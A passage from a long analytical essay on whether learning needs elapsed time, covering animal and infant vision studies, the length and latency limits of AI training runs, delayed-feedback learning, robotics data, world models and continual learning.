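Other experiments from the laboratory fit this reading fairly well. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, found that chicks learned to recognize objects well when the objects moved smoothly, but less well when the motion was not smooth. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with line drawings still performed at chance after more than 100 hours of seeing them, so long exposure was not enough by itself. The results of *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* fit less well, because many chicks recognized an object from new angles after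 seeing only three images of it, 15 degrees apart. Gradual change may therefore help chicks without being strictly necessary.

There are also doubts about the displays. Wood reported in a related study that chicks come to prefer slowly rotating objects. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to reproduce this and found no clear preference with a blue cube. With objects more like Wood's, 21 chicks spent 58% of their time near the faster one. Lemaire suspected that the screens caused the disagreement, because some chicks can see flicker at up to 115 flashes a second. The films in Wood's preference study ran at 24 frames a second. At that rate, an object that turns once in 1.25 seconds jumps 12 degrees between frames, so it moves less smoothly than one that turns once in five seconds, which jumps 3 degrees. But when Lemaire showed films at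 24 frames a second on a better screen, the chicks still preferred the fast object, so the frame rate alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

Lemaire measured which object chicks prefer, and a chick could prefer a fast object while learning more from a slow one. The failure to reproduce the preference therefore doesn't refute the recognition experiment, but it is a reason to repeat that experiment in another laboratory, with more chicks and faster screens.

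### Infants' views, in order and out of order

What human infants see also changes slowly at first. A three-month-old can't move around on her own and sees much the same scene for minutes at a time. Later she sits, crawls and picks things up, and what she sees changes faster. *The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning* (Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as an ordered series of training sets, produced by the infant's developing abilities.

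In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested whether this order is useful. They used video from head cameras that 29 infants wore at home, at ages 2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months. They took 1.45 million frames, or about 13 hours, from each age group. They trained a network to fill in hidden parts of short clips, in three stages of 5,000 steps each. One version started with video from the youngest infants and ended with the oldest, and another used the reverse order. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's output to recognize actions and how objects moved.

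The developmental order gave the best results and the reverse order the worst, although both networks had the same videos and took the same number of steps. Networks trained on a random mixture of ages, or first on video from adults, also did worse than the developmental order. To find out why, Sheybani and colleagues made the age groups more alike, either by using single frames instead of moving clips or by choosing frames with about the same number of edges. The advantage of the developmental order then largely disappeared, so it seems to arise because the youngest infants' views are simpler and change more slowly.

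"Slow" here means that consecutive frames are similar, however fast the network processes them. The chick experiments can't separate the effect of this similarity from the effect of processing speed. Keeping the frames in order also helped less as training got longer, and it helped less with two other learning methods. With only three runs of each kind, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

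*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* reports a similar benefit. Networks that saw pictures altered to resemble an infant's limited vision before ordinary training were better at recognizing objects and judging depth than networks without this start. Since early blur permanently harmed the networks that Achille and colleagues trained, an infant-like beginning probably helps only if it ends soon enough. The order of an infant's visual experience depends on how quickly its muscles and eyes mature, but a machine can go through the same order in an afternoon.

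### Sensitive periods and long childhoods

In a sensitive period, experience has effects that it can't have later. Closing one of a kitten's eyes for a few days in its second month makes the visual cortex largely stop responding to that eye, while closing an adult cat's eye for much longer has little such effect. Sheybani and colleagues note that when dense cataracts disrupt babies' first months of vision, they can have trouble with some kinds of visual recognition for life, even though doctors remove the cataracts and many years of normal sight follow. A lack of total visual experience can't explain this trouble. These people lacked normal vision early in life, and later experience didn't make up for it.

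Sheybani and colleagues suggest that the earliest experience may itself limit what a learner can get from later experience, without any change in the brain's chemistry. Critical periods in neural networks show that this is possible, and it is probably part of the explanation, but chemistry also plays a direct part. Hensch, Fagiolini and colleagues studied mice that lack one of the enzymes for making GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The sensitive period for vision didn't start in these mice until the researchers gave them diazepam, which strengthens GABA's effect, and it could then start even in adulthood. A drug can therefore change the age at which the period starts, which would be hard to explain if only the amount of learning so far mattered.

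Human childhood is long even compared with that of other apes, and a natural explanation is that people have a great deal to learn. Studies of hunting in forager societies support this. Among the Ache of Paraguay, men are strongest in their twenties but bring back the most food per hour of hunting at around forty, so they seem to keep improving for some twenty years after they have grown up. But much of what a hunter learns depends on what animals do, and he can't make them do it faster, so this is at least as good an example of the weak claim as of the middle one.

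Another explanation for the length of childhood is the brain's demand for energy. Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at around age five, a child's brain uses energy equal to about two thirds of what the whole body needs at rest. The body grows most slowly at about the same age. Children may stay small for so long partly because they can't supply enough energy for both the brain and fast growth. Both explanations could be true, and comparing species can't easily separate them, because humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, diet and social life as well as in the length of childhood.

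### Learners that nobody can copy

None of these studies can compare one long life with ten short lives combined, and better experiments on animals couldn't either. Biologists can compare a long education with a short one, or an early experience with a late one, but they can't copy a trained chick, give each of ten copies a different week of experience, and merge them into one bird. Even identical twins share only their genes, and neither starts with what the other has learned. In reply to Byrnes's imaginary biologist, Branwen objected that animals would learn serially even if their way of learning didn't require it. The slow methods that brains use may be the best available to a learner with one body and one stream of experience, yet far from the best for a learner without those limits.

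Some animals pool their experience in a limited way. When a honeybee colony needs a new home, hundreds of scouts search in different directions and report what they find by dancing. The colony explores in parallel and settles on one site, often within a few days. But a scout's dance conveys only a site's direction, distance and quality, not the flying skill she used to reach it. People can share much more through speech and writing, but a pupil still has to practise what the teacher describes.

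## How long real training runs take, and what limits shortening them

*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports that the first Transformer trained for 12 hours in 2017 and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, trained for about two months in 2024. The Transformer ran on eight chips and Llama on about 16,000. Llama's run lasted 120 times as long on 2,000 times as many chips, so it used about 240,000 times as many chip-hours, and each chip was also much faster. Most of the growth in computation therefore came from doing more at once.

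### Why runs have been getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020 (90% range: 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. The estimate comes from 38 models, each among the five largest by training computation at publication.

Developers lengthen runs mainly because it is the easiest way to get more computation. The same chips do twice as much work in twice the time, without a larger data centre or a faster network. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. The trend would look the same whether or not elapsed time had any value of its own, so it doesn't support the strong claim.

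According to their training log, Meta's engineers could rarely train OPT, an earlier model, on its cluster of 128 machines for more than a day or two before something failed. Training can resume from saved weights, so these failures make a run slower and more expensive but don't ruin it.

### When it pays to start later

A laboratory that wants the best possible model by a certain date has a reason not to start too early, because chips improve while it waits. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. Suppose the laboratory has a fixed budget, buys its chips on the day it starts, and trains for L years up to the deadline. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total computation is proportional to

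L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time the chips have to work, and the second is the penalty for buying them early. The product is greatest when the run length L is 1/g. For chips alone, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year, so the best run lasts about 3.6 years. By the same deadline, a one-year run would do 58% as much computation as the best run, and a seven-year run would do 75% as much.

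Budgets and training methods also improve, which makes waiting more attractive.

| What improves while the laboratory waits | Combined growth rate per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and training methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| All three | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

If a laboratory can add new chips during a training run, a growing budget is no reason to delay starting. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case where the laboratory can do this but must keep the training method it started with. In that case, the best run length is 10.2 months.

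Epoch AI now assumes that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year and that better methods make each unit of computation three times as effective. The combined growth rate is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or 1.40 per year, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. On the same trend, a typical frontier run would have lasted about six months in mid-2026.

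The longest of 95 training runs of known length took six months, which is shorter than every limit in the table. But past runs fit the reasoning behind those limits less well. A laboratory weighing training time against better chips would buy recent ones, yet the average run used a chip design about two and a half years old. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so many laboratories could have gained by training for longer.

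Some of the model's assumptions are too simple. New chips arrive every year or two, so a laboratory that delays by three months will often buy the same ones. It can also use its chips for something else after the run, whereas the model counts their whole price against one training run. Developers seem to weigh how fast a model is still improving against the customers and attention they lose by releasing it late. A limit of around nine months is still plausible, but it depends on competition and prices rather than on how learning works. The reason for the limit would disappear if chips and methods stopped improving.

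A laboratory that rents its chips rather than owning them, and rents only a small share of those available, does best to wait until just before its deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of them. How short the run can be depends on the steps that must happen one after another.

### The shortest possible run

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much adding chips could shorten a training run. When many chips share the work of one layer, they have to exchange results before the next layer can begin. Each exchange takes a minimum time, called latency, however little data is sent. Adding chips reduces each chip's share of the arithmetic but not the latency.

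Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified network has two large multiplications per layer, which must run in sequence on the forward pass and again on the backward pass. A gradient step therefore takes at least 4 × layers × latency. They used a latency of 9 microseconds. They had found that a multiplication on NVIDIA's A100 chip takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it is, and communication between chips takes a few microseconds more.

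The number of steps depends on the size of the model. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N weights makes the best use of computation if it trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that takes 20N/B steps. The run fits into a time t only if

(20N/B) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ t

which gives a limit on the size of the model:

N ≤ t × B / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI estimates that the largest model anyone could train in three months, however many chips they had, would have about 400 trillion weights, assuming batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, some two million times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

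The same formula gives the shortest run for a model of a more familiar size. A model with a trillion weights needs 20 trillion tokens, or 5 million steps of 4 million tokens. Each step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.32 milliseconds, so the whole run takes at least 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

Nobody could finish this run in six hours today. It takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would need at least 2.8 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips working at full rated speed. They would work far below that speed, because with the job split into such small pieces, each chip would spend most of its time moving numbers instead of multiplying them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for a three-month run on H100s, this waste becomes serious at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In their formula, the threshold grows with the square of the time allowed. For the trillion-weight model, the formula implies that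 waste becomes serious when the run is shortened to about a week, on roughly 200,000 H100s. Runs much shorter than that would be increasingly wasteful, and none could take less than six hours.

Llama's run took far longer than its sequential steps required. Meta's batch schedule implies about 1.1 million steps, so over two months each step averaged 4.7 seconds. With 120 layers and the same latency, a step could take about a thousandth of that, and the whole chain of steps would take 80 minutes. The run took two months because 16,000 chips needed that long to do the arithmetic, so its duration is very weak evidence of how much serial time the learning required.

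### What could move the limit

The batch size matters most, because increasing it, up to the critical size, reduces the number of steps. The calculation's batch of 4 million tokens is small by current standards. For a run of 20 trillion tokens, the law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to small models gives a critical batch size of about 32 million tokens. At that size, the trillion-weight model would need about 630,000 steps, and the minimum training time would fall from six hours to 45 minutes.

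The maximum computation in a three-month run depends on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the two to grow at about the same rate, so their effects would cancel. If batches could grow much faster than layers, the limit might be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would use more energy than the whole world does in a year, so latency would hardly matter. They stress that researchers know little about how batch size should grow in the largest models, and even less about how far a network can be made wider instead of deeper without getting worse.

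Better hardware would help less. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that technology like today's could reduce it about tenfold at most, because chips would then take only a few times as long to communicate with each other as to read their own memory. That reduction would shorten the six hours to 36 minutes, with the number of steps unchanged.

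The calculation is also optimistic in some ways. It ignores chip failures, which become a constant problem when a run uses millions of chips. It assumes that the time for an exchange doesn't grow with the number of chips, although with some common methods it does. And it covers only the main stage of training, where all the text exists beforehand.

Reinforcement learning has a longer minimum duration because the model has to write each attempt one token at a time. With the same 120 layers and 9 microseconds, each token takes at least 2.16 milliseconds, so an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes at least 71 seconds. If each of 3,000 updates had to wait for attempts of that length, the run would take at least 59 hours, almost ten times the minimum for the 5 million steps of the trillion-weight model. If 15 large updates were enough, as in Tencent's experiment, the minimum would be 18 minutes.

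So even if the middle claim is right and learning needs millions of successive steps, a machine could run them in hours or days.

### Records on a fixed task

Chip makers compete on *MLPerf Training*, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how quickly a system can train a model to a fixed level of quality. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported finishing the test based on Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes, using 8,192 chips. The record the previous November had been 10 minutes on 5,120 chips.

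The seven minutes exclude Llama's original training, because the test starts from Meta's finished model, as MLCommons explains. The test's designers first tried starting from a copy trained on only 32 billion tokens, but the results varied too much from run to run. They then switched to the finished model and replaced its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so that the model would have something new to learn. The clock stops when the model reaches a target loss.

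The test for GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model, does start from random weights, but it covers only a "representative sliver" of full training (MLCommons, 2026). Its designers chose a target loss that took about 6.5 hours to reach in their own runs (MLCommons, 2026). NVIDIA's record is 7.43 minutes on 512 chips, about 52 times faster. Competitors can choose their own batch size and learning rate, so NVIDIA's run may have needed more text to reach the same loss.

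The results for DeepSeek-V3 show how the benefit of extra chips declines. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* lists times for two generations of NVIDIA systems. (The article gives them in seconds, but NVIDIA's own figure for the fastest run shows that they are minutes.)

| Chips | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 27.6 | not listed |
| 2,048 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
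| 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

On the older GB200 system, sixteen times as many chips made training about eight times faster. This is close to what Amdahl's law predicts if about 1.7 minutes of the run is fixed and the chips share the rest equally. If so, no number of GB200 chips would finish the test in less than about 1.7 minutes. For the newer GB300, the same calculation gives a fixed time of about 50 seconds, so the newer system seems to have shortened the part of the run that adding chips doesn't shorten. These are rough estimates from three or four results each, and the fixed time probably includes delays unrelated to the chain of gradient steps.

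Faster chips still shorten training where adding more chips is less effective. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 chips in its new Vera Rubin system trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target twice as fast as 1,024 GB300s.

All these runs reached the required loss, whether they took half an hour or two minutes, as we would expect if seconds don't matter in themselves. But the test measures only the loss, so it couldn't detect whether a faster run had produced a model that was worse in some other way. It also provides little evidence about whether years could matter, because even the slowest of these runs finished within hours.

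### Abilities learned in months

Models from real training runs are better evidence about longer periods. Language models trained for months now write working software, solve competition mathematics problems and carry out long series of actions on a computer. A person needs years of education to do any of these well. The strong claim is false if it means that such abilities require years of wall-clock time.

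The models are less dependable on long, loosely defined projects, where somebody has to notice when the original plan no longer makes sense, and people still have to check much of the models' work. The judgement these projects require is closer to what Ana meant by common sense than competition mathematics is. A defender of the strong claim could say that such judgement takes twenty years to acquire, but would have to explain why it depends on elapsed time if algebra and programming don't.

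There are other explanations for the weakness. Text mostly records finished work, and much less often the months in which a project went wrong and somebody slowly realised it. During the main stage of training, a model also gets little feedback on its own decisions. Running the same training more slowly would not supply either kind of experience.

The successes are just as hard to interpret. V4-Pro was trained on as much text as a person could read in about three million years, so someone could argue that the amount of experience made up for the lack of time. The strong claim would then be much weaker than Ana's version, because data could replace years. It would also remain unclear whether a learner with only as much experience as a child could do as well in three months.

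Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't separate the two either. Each year's largest models have trained for about 1.4 times as long as the previous year's, but with four to five times as much computation, and usually with better methods and more text.

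## Learning from feedback that arrives at the world's pace

When a company trains a model on text, all the answers are on a disk before training starts. But a robot learning to stack cups has to wait to see whether the cups stand, and a doctor trying a new treatment has to wait to see whether the patient recovers. The weak claim is about learners like these, for whom elapsed time matters.

Suppose a robot is learning to assemble an engine. An attempt takes 10 hours, nobody can tell whether it has worked until the end, and the robot needs 1,000 successive updates, each based on attempts it made after the previous one. The shortest possible training time is

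1,000 updates × 10 hours = 10,000 hours, or about 417 days.

A million robots working side by side would make each update more accurate, but training would still take 417 days. Faster chips wouldn't help either, because the engine parts don't move any faster. To finish sooner, the engineers have to change one of the conditions in the example.

| Change | Training time |
|---|---|
| None | 417 days |
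| Half of the updates use old records | 208 days |
| Larger batches cut the number of updates to an eighth | 52 days |
| A new set of attempts starts every hour | 42 days |
| A reliable sign of success appears after one hour | 42 days |

Each change has a limitation. Larger batches let Tencent train a model on mathematics problems with one eighth as many updates, but a robot that always drops the first bolt would learn little from eight times as many failed attempts.

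If a new set of attempts starts every hour, the learner can update once an hour after the first results arrive. But each attempt starts without the lessons of the nine sets still under way, so in 42 days only about a hundred attempts can each build on the result of the one before. A task made up of a thousand discoveries that each depend on the last would still take 417 days.

Rewarding early signs of success shortens the wait for feedback while keeping the chain of updates intact. Suppose the robot has learned to estimate its chance of success, and tightening a certain bolt raises the estimate from 40% to 55%. The training program can reward that move immediately instead of waiting for the finished engine. This is the idea behind temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. At first, though, the robot has to learn its estimates from complete attempts. Early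 signs can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a trial found that two of them led to more deaths than a placebo.

A program can learn from old records without waiting, but they show what an earlier version of the learner did. The program can correct for this by giving more weight to records of actions that the current version is more likely to take than the earlier one was. This correction fails when attempts are long. If the current version is 1.2 times as likely as the earlier one to make each of the 100 moves in a record, that record counts about 83 million times and outweighs all the others.

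### What a delay costs

The robot in the example does nothing while it waits, but many learners have to keep acting. A website has to choose an advertisement for the next visitor before it has recorded whether the last one clicked. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) calculated how much such delays increase regret, which is how much less a learner earns than if it had made the single best choice every time.

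Suppose 5% of visitors click on one advertisement and 3% on another, and the website is always waiting for 99 answers. At worst, it shows the weaker advertisement 99 more times than it would have done without the delay, which loses about two clicks. The loss is the same for ten thousand visitors as for ten million. When each option has a fixed chance of success, a delay therefore only adds to the regret:

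regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum, over all options, of (shortfall × most answers outstanding)

An option's shortfall is how much less it earns on average than the best one. The method that achieves this bound keeps a separate queue of answers for each advertisement. An ordinary learning algorithm, designed for immediate answers, picks an advertisement and takes the next answer from that advertisement's queue. If the queue is empty, the website keeps showing that advertisement until an answer arrives. This works because an old answer is as informative as a new one.

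If the visitors' tastes may change in any way at all, old answers can be worthless. With 99 answers outstanding, the website can run 100 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy hears about its last choice before it makes another. But each copy then learns from only one visitor in a hundred. If the algorithm's regret over n decisions is at most f(n) without a delay, a constant delay of d decisions raises the bound to

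(d + 1) × f(n/(d + 1))

For many algorithms f(n) grows roughly as √n. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 visitors is then 100 without the delay and 100 × √100, or 1,000, with it. The delay multiplies the regret by ten, however long the website runs. No method could do much better if the best advertisement changes after every hundred visitors, because by the time the website learns about one group, it is already serving the next. The proof of this covers only learners who eventually find out what every option would have earned. Joulani and colleagues believed that the difference between adding and multiplying holds more widely, but they couldn't prove it.

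Neither formula includes clock time. A doctor who treats one patient a month and sees the result within a week is not set back by the delay. If a thousand doctors start on the same day, they make a thousand decisions before the first result comes in, so learning in parallel can make a delay more harmful.

These results apply to a learner that knows all its options from the start, as in the trial with two treatments, where five rounds did almost as well as a million. If recovery took a year, those five rounds would take about five years. The theory doesn't cover the robot with the engine, whose updates change what it can try next.

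### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models do. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. A robot needs video together with the motor commands that produced the movements, and little of that exists. Much of it comes from people steering robots by remote control through tasks such as folding towels. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of activity, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, a robot dataset of comparable size to the language model's would take about 100,000 years to collect.

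This is a shortage of experience, and it doesn't show that learning needs a minimum time. A hundred thousand robots could collect the same data in one year if somebody paid for them and their operators. Collection has already become faster. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data in under a year. That is over eleven years of activity, and at that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 9,000 years.

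A robot may also need much less data than a language model. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people can learn to steer today's robots through useful work with very little training. The hardware is evidently good enough, and a learner like a human needs only a little practice. Patel therefore thinks robotics needs better learning algorithms. If he is right, the data gap shows how inefficient current methods are.

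Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work before they are versatile. Over four years, parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in warehouses from more than 100 million parcels, or about one parcel every seven seconds per machine. A machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Since most parcels are sorted correctly, the machines probably learn most from the rare failures, and a fleet has far more of these than one machine does. Waymo's driverless taxis also pool their experience. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering, which makes the robots reliable enough to earn money while they gather data.

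This plan has a serial element that more robots wouldn't remove. Nobody can collect data from general-purpose robots at work until such robots exist. Ambi's machines had to sort parcels well enough for customers to use them before their data could help with stacking, a quite different skill. Goldberg expects fleets to spread this way from one skill to the next. Each stage has to be good enough to deploy before it can supply data for the next, and its length depends on customers and factories as well as on learning.

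### Practising in an imagined world

Simulation would avoid the wait. It works well for robots that walk or fly, as the thousands of simulated legged robots showed, but Goldberg calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Whether a gripper holds a glass depends on friction, tiny deformations and exactly where the surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass.

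OpenAI measured such a loss in 2018 with a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block to requested positions. The hand averaged about 43 turns in a row in the simulator and about 19 in reality, out of a maximum of 50. The engineers had varied the friction, weights and other properties in the simulator so that the hand would learn to cope with real conditions. When they trained it without this variation, the real hand managed about one turn.

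Engineers can also train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and let the learner practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built one for Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks. Their system, Dreamer 4, first learned from recorded play to predict the next picture from the previous pictures and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning in imagined games, each starting from a moment in the recordings. A penalty kept its behaviour fairly close to that of the recorded players.

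Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI system that used a hundred times as much data. One part of its network learned to predict future rewards, which gave the learner the kind of early sign of success that would help the robot with the engine. The learner could then judge a move without playing an imagined game to the end. Hafner and colleagues discounted later rewards by 0.3% a step, so a reward a thousand steps ahead was worth about 5% of an immediate one.

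The world model runs on a single chip at about the speed of the game, so one imagined game may not be much shorter than a real one. Most of the gain comes from running many imagined games at once without needing the real environment. Avoiding the real environment is often the main benefit for robots, because a clumsy learner can break things.

Minecraft is a computer program, so success there doesn't show that the method works with real cups and towels. Several projects in 2026 tested world models on physical robots. In *WoVR+* (2026), a robot system that had learned from demonstrations made 120 real attempts at each of six tasks. The researchers trained a world model on these attempts, then updated the system 50 times inside that model with no new attempts by the robots. Its average success rate on the real tasks rose from 39.2% to 55.8%. If each update had required new real attempts, the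 researchers would have had to wait for the robots 50 times instead of once. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a larger improvement, from 43.4% to 75.1% across four tasks, after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model.

These gains depend on how accurate the world model is. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two versions of a robot system that had the same starting skills and the same amounts of real and imagined practice, but different world models. The version whose world model followed the robot's actions more faithfully ended with a success rate 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four real tasks. With 25 trials per task, this is a difference of three to six successes per task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

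A world model is also least reliable where it would be most useful, because a robot that improves reaches situations missing from the records. *WorldSample* (2026) addresses this by updating the model during training with the robot's latest attempts. A model trained on general video poorly predicted what the robot would see, and the robot's own attempts helped more than demonstrations alone, probably because they included failures and recoveries. Adding imagined experience to real practice gave an average success rate of 82% on five tasks, compared with 56% for an established method that learned from real practice with human help. The robot still succeeded only 42% of the time on the hardest task.

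Very little real practice can be enough. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a world model that its developers adapted to a real robot using ten recorded attempts, none of them successful. A planner that used the model to try out actions in advance succeeded 70% of the time on one task and 60% on another, while a planner without it succeeded 10% of the time on both. This fits Byrnes's view that a little real-world practice at the end would be enough. He argued that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, so the reverse should work too. But the robot's tasks take seconds or minutes, and predicting where a cup will land is much easier than predicting how a patient will feel in a year or what customers will buy.

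### Agents that live through months

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mainly from such slow consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress because it can't contain discoveries that no human has made. They say an agent should instead learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. It should also learn from the effects of its actions, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, rather than from an expert's opinion of whether the actions look sensible.

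"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses a historical example to illustrate the danger of learning only from people. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. An agent that never does this would be stuck with the beliefs of its time.

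Silver and Sutton's best example of success involves hardly any waiting, though. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more, guided by a program that checks proofs at machine speed. They also suggest rewarding a scientific agent for its effect on carbon dioxide levels, but each effect might take years to measure. As a partial remedy, they propose that the agent use a world model to predict the consequences of its actions and correct the model as real results come in.

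Tom Reed is more sceptical about replacing the world with a model of it. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that a company couldn't produce a generally superhuman system inside a data centre, even if AI did all the research there. Most skills take practice, and for most jobs no record of that practice exists, so even a method that learned a thousand times more from each example would have no examples to learn from. Programmers leave their work behind as text, but the text about negotiating or running a company mostly describes the work instead of recording it.

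Reed thinks simulation can't replace feedback from the world, because nobody knows what customers want until someone offers them something. A system that practises against its own tests may only get better at those tests. He cites a finding that, on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks for testing AI, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also describes preparing for weeks for a twelve-hour board game, where his plans were useless after five minutes because the other players didn't do what he had imagined.

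Reed concludes that the practice a system needs has to happen in the real world "in serial time". He gives good reasons to think that a system needs real customers, but his case for serial time is weaker, because a thousand copies can deal with a thousand customers on the same day. The practice has to be serial only if one lesson must be absorbed before the next is useful, or if the occasions for practice come one at a time. In a comment on Patel's December essay, a reader gives winning a war as an example, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

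### Learning on the job

Current language models get little lasting benefit from their own work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) reports spending over a hundred hours trying to use them to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He found that they did these tasks moderately well but didn't improve the way his human editors did. A model might begin to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

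He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, they have to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before playing for the first time. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become. Similarly, a model that starts each session by reading notes about earlier ones doesn't gain the skill itself.

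The saxophone argument is mainly about storage rather than the length of experience. The students may have thousands of hours of practice between them, but their written notes preserve little of it. A single student who practised at a hundred times normal speed, with a saxophone and a teacher that could keep up, would not have this problem. Separately, Patel argues that training takes longer when an agent has to work on a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. At that pace, 1,000 successive updates would take at least 83 days.

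*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that long inputs and good memory systems can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, partly because changing the weights during use tends to make a model forget other things. Six months at 30,000 words a day comes to about 5.5 million words, and a model that could use that much text well at once might know an employer's habits as thoroughly as a human assistant would. This approach seems more promising for preferences and facts than for skills like playing the saxophone. Patel doubts that summaries are enough even for office work. A coding assistant he used sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

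In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any office job by doing it, as easily as a person does. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still described models as writing notes from one session to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers train a model before its release and have to retrain it to update what it knows. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

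Narrower products already learn from use. In September 2025, the software company Cursor described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company released a version to its users, recorded which suggestions they accepted, updated the weights and released the next version. Each round took one and a half to two hours, and the model handled over 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This works partly because a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds. Acceptance is only an early sign of whether the edit was a good idea, which may not become clear until months later.

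### Sharing what each copy learns

Patel himself gives the main reply to his argument. A human employee's experience stays with that person, but if a model could learn on the job, its copies could pool what they learned, and a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him that agents might be deployed, specialize, and then send what they had learned back to a central model that trained on all of it.

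There are two ways to do this. The developer could merge the copies' weights, which is risky when the copies have formed different habits by acting separately. Patel agrees that merging might be harder than updating a model for one user. Or the developer could collect records of what the copies did and train one model on them, as Ambi and Cursor do. That avoids incompatible weights, but the developer needs the customers' permission to use the records.

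A shared model is also cheaper to run. Patel cites a rough calculation that a model like DeepSeek-V3 has to write more than 2,400 texts at once to make full use of its chips. A personal version of the weights, writing one text at a time for one person, might use the chips a hundred times less efficiently.

Each additional copy would add less as the number of copies grows. Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, but that depends on how rare the important cases are. If a problem comes up in one job out of 100,000, a thousand copies that each do one job have about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a million copies would see it about ten times. Large fleets are therefore most useful for learning about rare events, such as the dropped parcels.

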